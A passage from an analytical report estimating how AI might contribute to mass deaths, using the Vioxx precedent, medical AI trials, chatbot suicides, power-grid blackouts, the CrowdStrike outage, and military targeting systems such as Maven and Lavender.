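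### Vioxx

Among approved products, the closest precedent for a slow death toll that can be traced to one cause is the painkiller rofecoxib. The American company Merck sold it as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004, mostly to people with arthritis. Its selling point was being easier on the stomach than older painkillers. More than 80 million people took it, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

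Signs of harm to the heart appeared early. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, told a Senate committee about a Merck trial from before the approval. The trial, called study 090, had found nearly seven times the heart attack risk at a low dose (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). The label at approval did not mention heart attacks.

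The next signal came from VIGOR, a much larger trial that reached the FDA in June 2000. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could mean either that Vioxx damaged hearts or that naproxen protected them. Merck chose the second explanation. Information about heart risk was added to the label in April 2002. Graham complained that it was not in the "Warnings" section and that doctors kept prescribing the high dose as often as before.

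The argument ended after a trial tested Vioxx against a placebo in 2,586 patients. Forty-five patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 25 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than four years after the FDA received the VIGOR results.

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*. They put the excess at 88,000 to 140,000 American cases of serious coronary heart disease, meaning heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Their inputs were:

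- 106.7 million prescriptions, of which 17.6% were for the high dose;
- a normal heart attack rate of 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 people a year;
- a fivefold risk at the high dose and a twofold risk at the standard dose, both from Merck's trials.

This is the same calculation that opened this section. Assuming an average prescription lasted 25 days, which reproduces their range, Americans took the drug for about 7.3 million person-years, 1.3 million of them at high doses. At the lower heart attack rate, the fivefold risk adds about 41,000 cases among high-dose users, and the doubled risk adds about 48,000 among everyone else, for a total near 88,000. At the higher rate, the total is about 138,000.

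The number of these people who died is less certain. Graham and colleagues cited a national estimate that 44% of such cases are fatal, but in their own patient data the share was 27%. The table lists the main American estimates. Where a source gave the number of cases and the share that were fatal, deaths are calculated by multiplying the two.

| Estimate | Excess cases | Share who died | Deaths |
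|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, from patient records | nearly 28,000 | 30–40% | about 8,000–11,000 |
| *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* | about 100,000 | about 10% | about 10,000 |
| Graham, from trial risks | 88,000–139,000 | 30–40% | about 26,000–56,000 |
| Graham and colleagues, with the national share | 88,000–140,000 | 44% | about 39,000–62,000 |

Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, dismissed all such figures as "just speculation", CNN/Money (2004) reported. The figures are rough. The higher ones apply trial results to ordinary patients, who may differ from trial participants in age, health and how regularly they take their pills. Graham and colleagues found a smaller effect in patient records, where Vioxx users had 1.59 times the risk of people taking a rival drug, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.32. The study's estimate of 3.58 for the high dose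 rests on only ten patients with heart disease and eight without.

Still, an American death toll in the tens of thousands seems likely, and none of these estimates reaches 100,000. The drug may have killed that many people worldwide. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiplied 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 trial patients by 80 million users and got a potential 1.3 million extra events. That is probably far too high, because trial patients took the drug for up to three years and many ordinary users took it for weeks. But if a quarter of those events happened and 30% were fatal, about 100,000 people died.

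Class 1 anti-arrhythmic drugs, prescribed for irregular heartbeats, are a less famous case that may have been worse. They probably killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. At that rate, deaths would reach 100,000 in two years. An early trial of one of these drugs had recorded nine deaths on the drug and one on placebo, but nobody published the results.

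### Why it took five years

Graham named three conditions for a disaster of this kind: millions of users, an illness that is already common, and a modest increase in the risk of it. The harm is hard to notice because the illness is already common. When a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, the doctor has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller, so reporting systems that depend on a doctor's suspicion work poorly. Even overall, these systems miss more than 90% of serious drug reactions, according to an estimate that Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite.

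In their own study, they tested how soon routine health records could have revealed the problem, using data on 3,218 British Vioxx users who had had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. One method compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with their use in earlier months, and gave a clear signal two years after launch. A second method, which compared these patients with similar ones who had stayed well, took three years. If use was steady throughout, withdrawing the drug after two years would have prevented more than 60% of the harm.

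The researchers already knew which drug and which illness to check. A regulator without that hindsight who screens 1,000 harmless combinations of product and illness at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 50 false alarms. The two methods also gave different estimates of the increase in risk over the whole period, 83% from the first and 18% from the second, so they are better for detecting a problem than for estimating how many people it harmed.

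Regulators then have to decide how much proof to demand. Graham accused the FDA of treating a drug as safe until there was 95% certainty that it was not, and compared this with refusing to carry an umbrella at an 80% chance of rain. With a lower standard, regulators would pull some good products off the market, which also causes deaths. But if a product has 100 million users and causes one extra death per 1,000 users a year, more than 8,000 people die during each month of further study.

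### Medical AI

An AI tool that reads heart scans or proposes doses can meet Graham's first two conditions as easily as a painkiller can. It also has a weakness that Vioxx lacked, because its developer can change the software every month and doctors may check its output less carefully as they grow used to it. Vioxx tablets were chemically the same in 2004 as in 1999. A trial that compares a new tool only with an older one would repeat VIGOR's flaw, because both tools could make the same error.

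Many of the likely errors are omissions. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used American warning tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of about 27,700 hospital patients. The tool failed to flag two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not estimate how many died as a result, and doctors may have spotted many of those cases without the tool. When a patient dies after the tool gives no warning, the death looks like any other death from sepsis, so it would seldom be recorded in a database of AI incidents.

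Medical AI can also save lives on the same scale. In a randomised trial that Lin and colleagues published in 2024, software read the heart tracings of nearly 16,000 hospital patients in Taiwan and alerted doctors to those at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. If the effect held for ten million similar patients, the tool would prevent 70,000 deaths, but one trial in one health system is weak evidence for that. Rejecting such a tool for fear of a rare error would probably cause more deaths than it prevented.

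Much of the uncertainty comes from how few cases anyone checks. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then reviews a weekly sample.

Suppose the physicians find no serious failure in all 500 cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^500, which is about 5% when p = 0.6%. So 500 cases without a failure cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that the system fails about one patient in 170. More generally, after n cases without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and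 ruling out one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

For acne this hardly matters, because the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and a failure would rarely be dangerous. But Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. A 0.6% rate of serious error would be alarming there, since it would mean 6,000 serious errors across a million patients.

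The rule of three also works only if a reviewer can recognise a failure. A physician can see that a prescription is wrong, but often can't tell whether it caused a heart attack six months later. A trial would need roughly 150,000 people in each group to detect a rise from nine to ten deaths per 1,000 patients, and it would still miss the rise one time in five. Almost no product gets a trial that large before approval, so the first large test of a small added risk usually comes when the product is on sale.

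### Chatbots

General chatbots have far more users than any medical device, and nobody approves them as medical products. The publicly known deaths are individual cases, mostly suicides. Some led to lawsuits, including the deaths of a 14-year-old boy in Florida in 2024 and a 16-year-old boy in California in 2025. Counting such cases could underestimate or overestimate the toll. A case usually becomes public only if relatives find the conversations, so some deaths go uncounted. But people who are already in despair also turn to chatbots, so a conversation before a death does not establish that the chatbot contributed to it.

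In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users it reported that month, this comes to about 1.2 million people. These people may have been at risk, but the estimate doesn't measure how many died or how many sought help because of ChatGPT.

Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so among a billion chatbot users there would be about 90,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised that number by 5%, the formula gives 4,500 extra deaths a year, which would take about 22 years to add up to 100,000. To cause 100,000 deaths in a single year, chatbots would have to more than double the suicide rate among their users, and national statistics would show that quickly.

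Bad health advice could do more damage and be harder to detect. If a chatbot's reassurance led one user in 10,000 to put off treatment and die each year, a billion users would mean 100,000 deaths a year. The deaths would be spread across heart disease, cancer, infections and dozens of other causes, none of which would rise enough to attract attention. Nobody has measured whether the real rate is close to that, and chatbots also persuade some people to see a doctor when they would otherwise have stayed at home.

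## Could AI in essential services cause deaths on this scale?

Judging by past blackouts, an AI fault in the power supply would have to leave the whole United States without electricity for about a month to kill 100,000 people. In severe cold, nine days might be enough, and extreme heat could be worse. Electricity matters most because water, hospitals and emergency services all depend on it.

### From a software fault to a death

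Faults in these services mostly kill people indirectly, by taking away something they need. A rough estimate of the toll is:

deaths = people without the service × days × added deaths per person per day

Backup power prevents some deaths in a blackout. A hospital generator keeps ventilators running, but a patient who uses an oxygen machine at home may have only a few hours of battery. In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Blackouts also stop lifts, refrigerators and the pumps that supply water to buildings of more than six floors, as *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes. Some people die in fires started by candles or from carbon monoxide produced by generators run indoors.

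Losing two services at once seems to be much worse than losing one. Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, followed 45,439 people in Texas nursing homes through the storm of February 2021. In homes that lost both power and water, weekly mortality over the following weeks was 0.60 percentage points higher than the trend in unaffected homes would predict. The normal rate was about half a per cent, so deaths roughly doubled, although the plausible range for the increase is 0.04 to 1.16 points. Homes that lost only power or only water showed no clear increase.

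### Where AI controls and where it advises

In 2026, AI mostly advises the people who run power grids. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. A control-room tool from EPRI (2026), an American electricity research institute, sorts alarms and answers operators' questions. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is paying for tools that support operators in real time. Older automatic equipment acts without waiting for a person, for instance by disconnecting an overloaded line, but it follows fixed rules.

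Operators want to expand their use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, proposes AI-driven automation to reduce manual errors and improve real-time control. One obstacle, an expert told Wilden, is that many utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read and done. There is little public evidence of AI making control decisions in water treatment, hospital systems or ambulance dispatch.

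Software that only advises operators can still contribute to a disaster. The official American-Canadian investigation of the August 2003 North American blackout found that, before the blackout, a bug silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, and for more than an hour the operators did not know that their lines were failing. The alarm software did not control any equipment. An AI tool could also leave operators unaware of a failure if it ranked the crucial alarm 200th on a list.

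### What blackouts have cost in lives

The 2003 blackout affected 55 million people. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated about 90 excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from past rates) in New York City, where the power was fully back by the next evening. Accidental deaths there rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%. The death rate stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so the excess deaths were not just among people who would have died within days anyway.

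Texas had a longer outage in much worse weather. In February 2021, extreme cold raised demand for heating and froze power plants and gas equipment. Almost 70% of the people on the main grid lost power, for an average of 42 hours, and almost half lost running water, according to a University of Houston survey reported by The Texas Tribune (2021). The state's final count was 246 deaths, close to two-thirds of them from hypothermia, The Texas Tribune (2022) reported.

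That count includes only deaths that somebody connected to the storm. BuzzFeed News instead compared all deaths in the worst week with the number expected, and estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. It described an 80-year-old man who found his dialysis clinic closed, went home to a freezing trailer and died the next morning. His death certificate gives heart disease as the cause. Neighbouring states that froze but kept their power had no similar spike, which suggests that most of these people died because of the outage and not the cold alone.

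The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours in mild weather. Officials reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) found 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300, and no clear excess in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* reported a similar figure of 147 from Spain's official mortality monitoring. Over the full week the Spanish excess was no longer clear, possibly because some victims were so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

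All three outages were short. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, residents went without power for an average of 84 days, according to *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*. The island's government accepts an estimate of 2,975 excess deaths, and other estimates are as high as 4,645.

Dividing each toll by the number of people affected and the days they spent without power makes these events comparable. The populations are approximate.

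| Outage | People without power | Average length | Excess deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | about 1 day | 90 | 1.1 |
| Texas, 2021 | 12 million | 42 hours | 702 | 3.3 |
| Spain, 2025 | 45 million | 10 hours | 167 | 0.9 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million | 84 days | 2,975 | 1.1 |

Three of the four rates are close to one death per 100,000 people per day. The match is partly luck, because the Spanish range alone runs from 0.15 to 1.6, and the Puerto Rican toll includes people the hurricane killed in other ways. The Texas rate uses an estimate from *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* that 12 million people lost power. If the survey's figure of 70% is right, more people lost power and the rate falls to about two.

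At one death per 100,000 people per day, it would take ten billion person-days without power to cause 100,000 deaths. That is 29 days for all 340 million Americans, or six months for the 55 million people in the 2003 blackout area. At the Texas rate, a nationwide blackout would cause that many deaths in about nine days.

A long national outage would probably be deadlier per day than these figures imply. Hospital generators typically have fuel for only a few days. Puerto Rico could get supplies from the mainland, which still had power. During the Texas freeze, the whole state was affected at once, and the usual help from other cities never came. No country has lost all its power for a month, so nobody knows how quickly the death rate would climb.

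### A blackout during a heat wave

The highest published estimate for an American city comes from a simulation in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023). The study modelled a blackout during a severe five-day heat wave taken from the records of Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix. Each city loses all power for 48 hours, and then homes regain it gradually over the next 72. The researchers assigned each simulated resident a home and a daily routine, and computed the temperature that person would experience hour by hour.

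| City | Population | Heat deaths with power | Heat deaths in a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 420,000 | 2 | 6 |
| Detroit | 713,770 | 107 | 221 |
| Phoenix | 1,445,630 | 19 | about 13,250 |

In Phoenix, heat deaths rise about 700-fold in a blackout. (The paper gives this as 700%, which doesn't match its own totals.) Almost every home there has air conditioning, and outdoor temperatures in the chosen week reached 45 °C. Only about half of Detroit's homes have central air conditioning, so it has more heat deaths than Phoenix while the power is on, but a blackout increases them less.

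A blackout would have to hit seven or eight cities like Phoenix, with about 11 million residents in total, to cause 100,000 deaths. One blackout across the desert Southwest would come close, since the metropolitan areas of Phoenix, Las Vegas and Tucson have roughly 8.5 million residents. Reaching 100,000 would take nearly 900 cities like Detroit, counting only the deaths that the blackout adds. Phoenix alone would reach that number after about 38 days at the modelled pace, but most survivors would have left long before then.

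The model's death toll could be too high, because it assumes that everyone stays at home throughout, opening windows when that helps, and that nobody evacuates the elderly or brings generators to cooling centres. It could also be too low, because the model projects more than 800,000 emergency visits in a city with fewer than 3,000 emergency beds but does not add deaths from the resulting collapse in care.

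A bigger problem is how the model converts heat into deaths. No data exist on mortality in a blacked-out Phoenix, so Stone and colleagues translated each person's indoor heat into an equivalent outdoor temperature and applied death rates observed while the power was on. In those data, mortality in Phoenix rises by about 5.5% per degree. But 13,250 deaths in five days is about 75 times the normal number for a city of that size. At 5.5% per degree, an increase that large would take about 80 °C of additional heat, while the average temperature residents experience in the blackout rises only from 26.3 °C to 32.7 °C. The study calculates risk person by person, so its total doesn't correspond to a single temperature, but the result clearly depends on extending the observed relationship far beyond any real weather.

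Stone and colleagues defend the estimate by comparing it with heat deaths among homeless people in the Phoenix area. In 2021, heat killed 130 of roughly 8,200 homeless people there, or 1.6%, against about 0.9% of residents in the simulation. But the homeless deaths occurred over a whole summer, among people in poorer health. The French heat wave of August 2003 killed about 15,000 people, or 25 per 100,000, over three weeks in a country where few homes had air conditioning. The estimate for Phoenix is 917 per 100,000 in five days. The true number for Phoenix could easily be a tenth of the estimate, in which case 100,000 deaths would require about 75 such cities.

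### One update in 759 hospitals

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers, which crashed and kept restarting. An ordinary programming error caused the crashes, not an AI decision, but an AI product that updates itself could also spread a fault to many machines at once.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. The researchers were already scanning hospital networks from outside for a project to detect cyberattacks. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239, including health records, scan viewers and fetal monitors, directly concerned patients. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days because technicians had to repair each computer by hand.

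Tully and colleagues measured outages, not deaths, and could not see whether staff had found ways around the failures. A rough calculation suggests the toll was small compared with 100,000. About a third of American deaths, some 2,800 a day, happen in hospital. If losing its computers raises a hospital's death rate by 20%, which is a guess, a six-hour outage in a third of hospitals would kill about 50 people. At that rate, if every hospital in the country lost its systems, the extra deaths would reach 100,000 after six months. Even after cyberattacks, hospitals' downtime averages a little over 24 days, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

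An AI tool that keeps running but gives bad answers could be more dangerous than one that crashes, since staff notice a blank screen immediately. If an AI triage system used in every American hospital made patients 2% more likely to die, about 56 more people would die each day, and the additional deaths would reach 100,000 in just under five years.

### Many organisations, one model

Hospitals that buy AI tools from different companies may still depend on the same underlying model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) works out how sharing one model affects risk among AI agents, which take actions as well as make predictions. The paper is mainly about finance, but it also applies the result to hospital triage.

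In their model, each agent makes its own independent mistakes, and occasionally a shared shock, such as a bad model update, hits all of them. They look at the average harm per agent in the worst few per cent of cases. As the number of agents grows, this approaches:

M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

M is the size of the shared shock, p is its probability, 1 − τ is the share of cases that count as the worst, and μ is the average harm from independent mistakes. The formula requires p to be no larger than 1 − τ, and it does not include the number of agents. In the paper's example, the shock has size 1 and a probability of 3%, the worst cases are the worst 5%, and μ is 0.15. The shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst cases, so harm in those cases averages 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with 0.18 overall. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shared shock, average harm in the worst cases would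 fall towards 0.15 as agents were added.

Nagaraj and Lee stress that all these values are illustrative, and they estimate none of them from real systems. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the shock reaches every agent. Its practical use is as a warning that a health service with 500 triage agents has no more protection against a bad update than one with five, if all of them run the same model. How much protection a service needs depends on p and M, which are very hard to estimate because such an event may have happened only once, or never.

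Nagaraj and Lee argue that auditing afterwards doesn't help when the harm can't be undone, such as when someone acts on a wrong triage decision. They propose requiring human approval in the most urgent cases or limiting how many agents handle them. Using several different models also helps, though less than one might expect. In another of their simulations, agents with no shared model still failed together because they copied one another more under stress. This might happen at power companies if their separate AI systems all reacted to the same price spike by cutting supply.

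American grid operators' security rules currently allow no cloud services, according to *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) from NLR, a US national laboratory. An AI tool for the control room therefore has to run on local computers, which prevents a remote failure from disabling every control room at once. But local copies of the same model would still miss the same problems.

### Manual control, separate grids and fast repairs

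Sceptics can point out that people can take over manually, that grids are separate, and that engineers restore power quickly. The Iberian blackout supports them, because Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity at 12:33, and by 7:00 the next morning Spain was again meeting about 99% of demand. A software fault that leaves the equipment intact should usually be at least as easy to repair.

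Operators can control the grid manually only if they know what is happening, and those in Ohio in 2003 did not. Manual control also takes practice, and staff who have let an AI system balance the grid for ten years may struggle to do it themselves in a severe emergency.

Separating grids limits how far a failure can spread through the wires. The Texas grid is largely cut off from the rest of the country, so a collapse there could not have spread to neighbouring grids. For the same reason, Texas could not import enough power when its own plants froze. Separation also doesn't protect against faults in shared software, since one supplier can sell the same control system to every grid in the country.

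Power can be restored quickly only if the equipment survives. Puerto Rico needed more than 200 days to reconnect most residents after the hurricane destroyed its grid, and a month after the storm only nine of its 68 hospitals had power, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. Software can also destroy equipment. In a 2007 US government test called Aurora, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by switching its connection to the grid on and off at the wrong moments. An AI system with direct control of such switches could do the same by mistake, unless simple protective devices outside its control blocked the command.

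Texas came close to a much longer blackout in 2021. Operators cut power to millions of homes to stop the whole grid from collapsing, and ERCOT officials said afterwards that a total collapse could have lasted for months. Three months without power for the grid's 26 million customers would cause about 23,000 deaths at the usual rate of one per 100,000 people per day. Human operators made the decision to cut power in minutes, and ERCOT now hopes to use AI to improve this kind of real-time control.

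## What if people kill with the help of AI?

Wars killed more than 100,000 people long before armies used AI. Brown University's Costs of War Project attributes more than 940,000 deaths, over 432,000 of them civilian, to American-led wars since September 2001, according to Common Dreams. An AI system that helps an army fight can therefore contribute to a toll this large without malfunctioning, because its users already have the weapons and intend to kill.

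For the same reason, these deaths are the hardest to attribute to AI. Nobody at a taxi company wants a car to hit a cyclist, so a crash suggests that something went wrong. A commander who signs a strike order, by contrast, wants the target destroyed and might have found it without any software. Some forecasting rules exclude such deaths because the system correctly followed authorised orders. To measure what AI contributed, an investigator has to estimate how many people would have died if the same commander, government or terrorist had acted without it.

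### From data to an approved strike

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the main targeting software of the US military. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts, using computer vision software, which recognises objects in images. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the current system works. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can ask it for a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. For each target, it proposes a unit to carry out the strike, a weapon and a direction of attack. The commander approves a plan by clicking on the screen. Afterwards, the system reviews damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

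From late 2024, Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Accounts of its role differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war on Iran. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic because it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has brought in other AI companies.

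In that war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By day 38 they had struck 13,000. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that, according to the American commander in the region, processes that had taken hours or days took seconds. People officially review every target, but at this pace they have little time to do it and may accept a machine's output without checking it, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

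The review matters because the software makes many mistakes. According to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Bloomberg published the data in 2024, so the current version may be much better. The figures also cover objects in images, not struck targets.

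### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts range from 150 to 175. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which, according to Just Security, only the United States is known to operate in this conflict.

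The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017, new walls and entrances appear to have separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Erfan (2026) recounts these details from a Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The New York Times (2026) reported that the building was still coded as military when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the target to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

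In March, former military officials told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame. They believed the compound was a "deliberate" target, one that analysts choose in advance. It would have been on a list that the military had built up over decades and its lawyers examine. AI mostly helps with moving or unidentified targets, they said. Reviewers would have rechecked the site in the day or two before the strike, and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has established whether they did. An internet search would also have found the school.

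In September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's unpublished review described a larger role for AI. They blamed old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on Maven. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) summarises the findings in the same way. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. None of these staff reviewed the Minab site. Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff reportedly expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not flag the school.

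Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. It later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers missed. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but it is not the tacit admission that Erfan takes it to be, since companies often improve a product after an accident they did not cause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

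The March and September accounts are compatible. People made the database error years before the war, and AI may have made it less likely that anyone would catch it, both by speeding up the work and by giving staff the false impression that the software was checking. But a slower review might not have saved the school, because human reviewers had apparently left the building on the list for years despite having plenty of time. In 1988, an American warship with essentially no AI shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed the overwhelmed crew.

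So the Minab strike is good evidence that people can misuse a fast targeting system, but weak evidence that the system caused these deaths. The OECD's automated incident monitor still logged the use of Maven in Iran as an AI incident and listed the school among the harms (OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026)). Killing 100,000 people would take about 640 strikes as deadly as this one, which killed 156. That is roughly 5% of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 38 days.

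### Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly selected people as targets instead of places. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked 37,000 as suspects. A check of a sample had found that about 10% were marked wrongly. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They said that early in the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant, and that aircraft often bombed the suspects at home.

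The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the conditions set by international law and the army's own rules. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. No independent body has published an audit of Lavender, so outsiders cannot tell how often analysts overruled it.

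If the officers' account is right, the approval step did little to prevent errors. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked.

But the limit on civilian deaths mattered far more than the error rate. If the army had struck all 37,000 people and killed 15 bystanders each time, about 555,000 bystanders would have died. A perfectly accurate Lavender would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, because the rest would have come from strikes on correctly identified militants. Gaza's health ministry had counted only about 70,000 deaths from all attacks by late November 2025, so the army either struck far fewer of the suspects or usually killed far fewer bystanders. The calculation shows only how much the death toll depends on the limit. Commanders set that limit, so the software can hardly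 be blamed for it.

### How much of a war's death toll belongs to the software?

A targeting system changes both the number of strikes and the number of civilians killed in each one, and the two effects can go in opposite directions. As an invented example, suppose that an army without the software would hit 5,000 targets and kill four civilians at each, or 20,000 in all. With the software, it hits 13,000 targets and kills three civilians at each, or 39,000 in all. The army can correctly say that it kills 25% fewer civilians per strike, even though 19,000 more civilians have died in total. A gross count of deaths in strikes that involved the software gives 39,000.

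On these numbers, a war would have to be about five times as large for the software to add 100,000 deaths. Some past wars have been that large, so the software is a more realistic cause of 100,000 deaths than a fault in a fleet of cars. Reaching that number would require a long war with many targets, but no breakthrough or rare accident.

So far, the war on Iran does not support the argument that the software saves lives because faster strikes end wars sooner. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces, although the American commander had reportedly used up most of his target list by July. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

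Earlier wars provide little evidence about AI's effect on civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven there in December 2017, and finds more civilian harm afterwards and no evidence that AI had reduced it. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia nine months before Maven arrived, so the comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of the new rules. The numbers are also small. The monitoring group Airwars estimates that American forces have killed between 92 and 167 civilians in Somalia since 2007.

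AI's role in deaths can be clearer in single strikes. In 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian hideout of Islamic State's leader. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Shabibi, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from work. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If the account is accurate, the men would probably not have been attacked without the software, which makes this a stronger case for attributing deaths to AI than Minab, although far fewer people died.

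Outsiders can rarely make that judgement, because the number of strikes that used Maven is secret. In one exception, an American official publicly linked the system to particular strikes in Iraq in 2024. The military later admitted that those strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. The military may not keep a record of which strikes use AI, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Without such a record, the military could not work out the software's share either.

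If armies did keep records, they could compare similar strikes in the same war, some planned with the software and some without. The comparison would be unfair if commanders used the software mostly for urgent targets, where mistakes are more likely anyway. A better test would use old target files, some with known errors like the one at Minab. Researchers would randomly assign each analyst a file with or without the software's help, and either ten minutes or two hours to review it. They would then count the errors each group caught. This would separate the effect of the software from the effect of haste without putting anyone in danger. It would not measure how many more strikes the software leads an army to carry out, and those additional strikes caused all of the extra deaths in the invented war above.

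### Nuclear false alarms

A single nuclear weapon can kill 100,000 people. The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima killed between 70,000 and 140,000 by the end of 1945, and many modern warheads are much more powerful. The main danger from AI here is that a warning system could report an attack that is not happening and the people in charge could believe it.

A false alarm nearly led to nuclear war on 26 September 1983, without any AI involved. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, but said he had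 been only about 50% sure. Investigators concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds, which the system misidentified as the flames of missiles.

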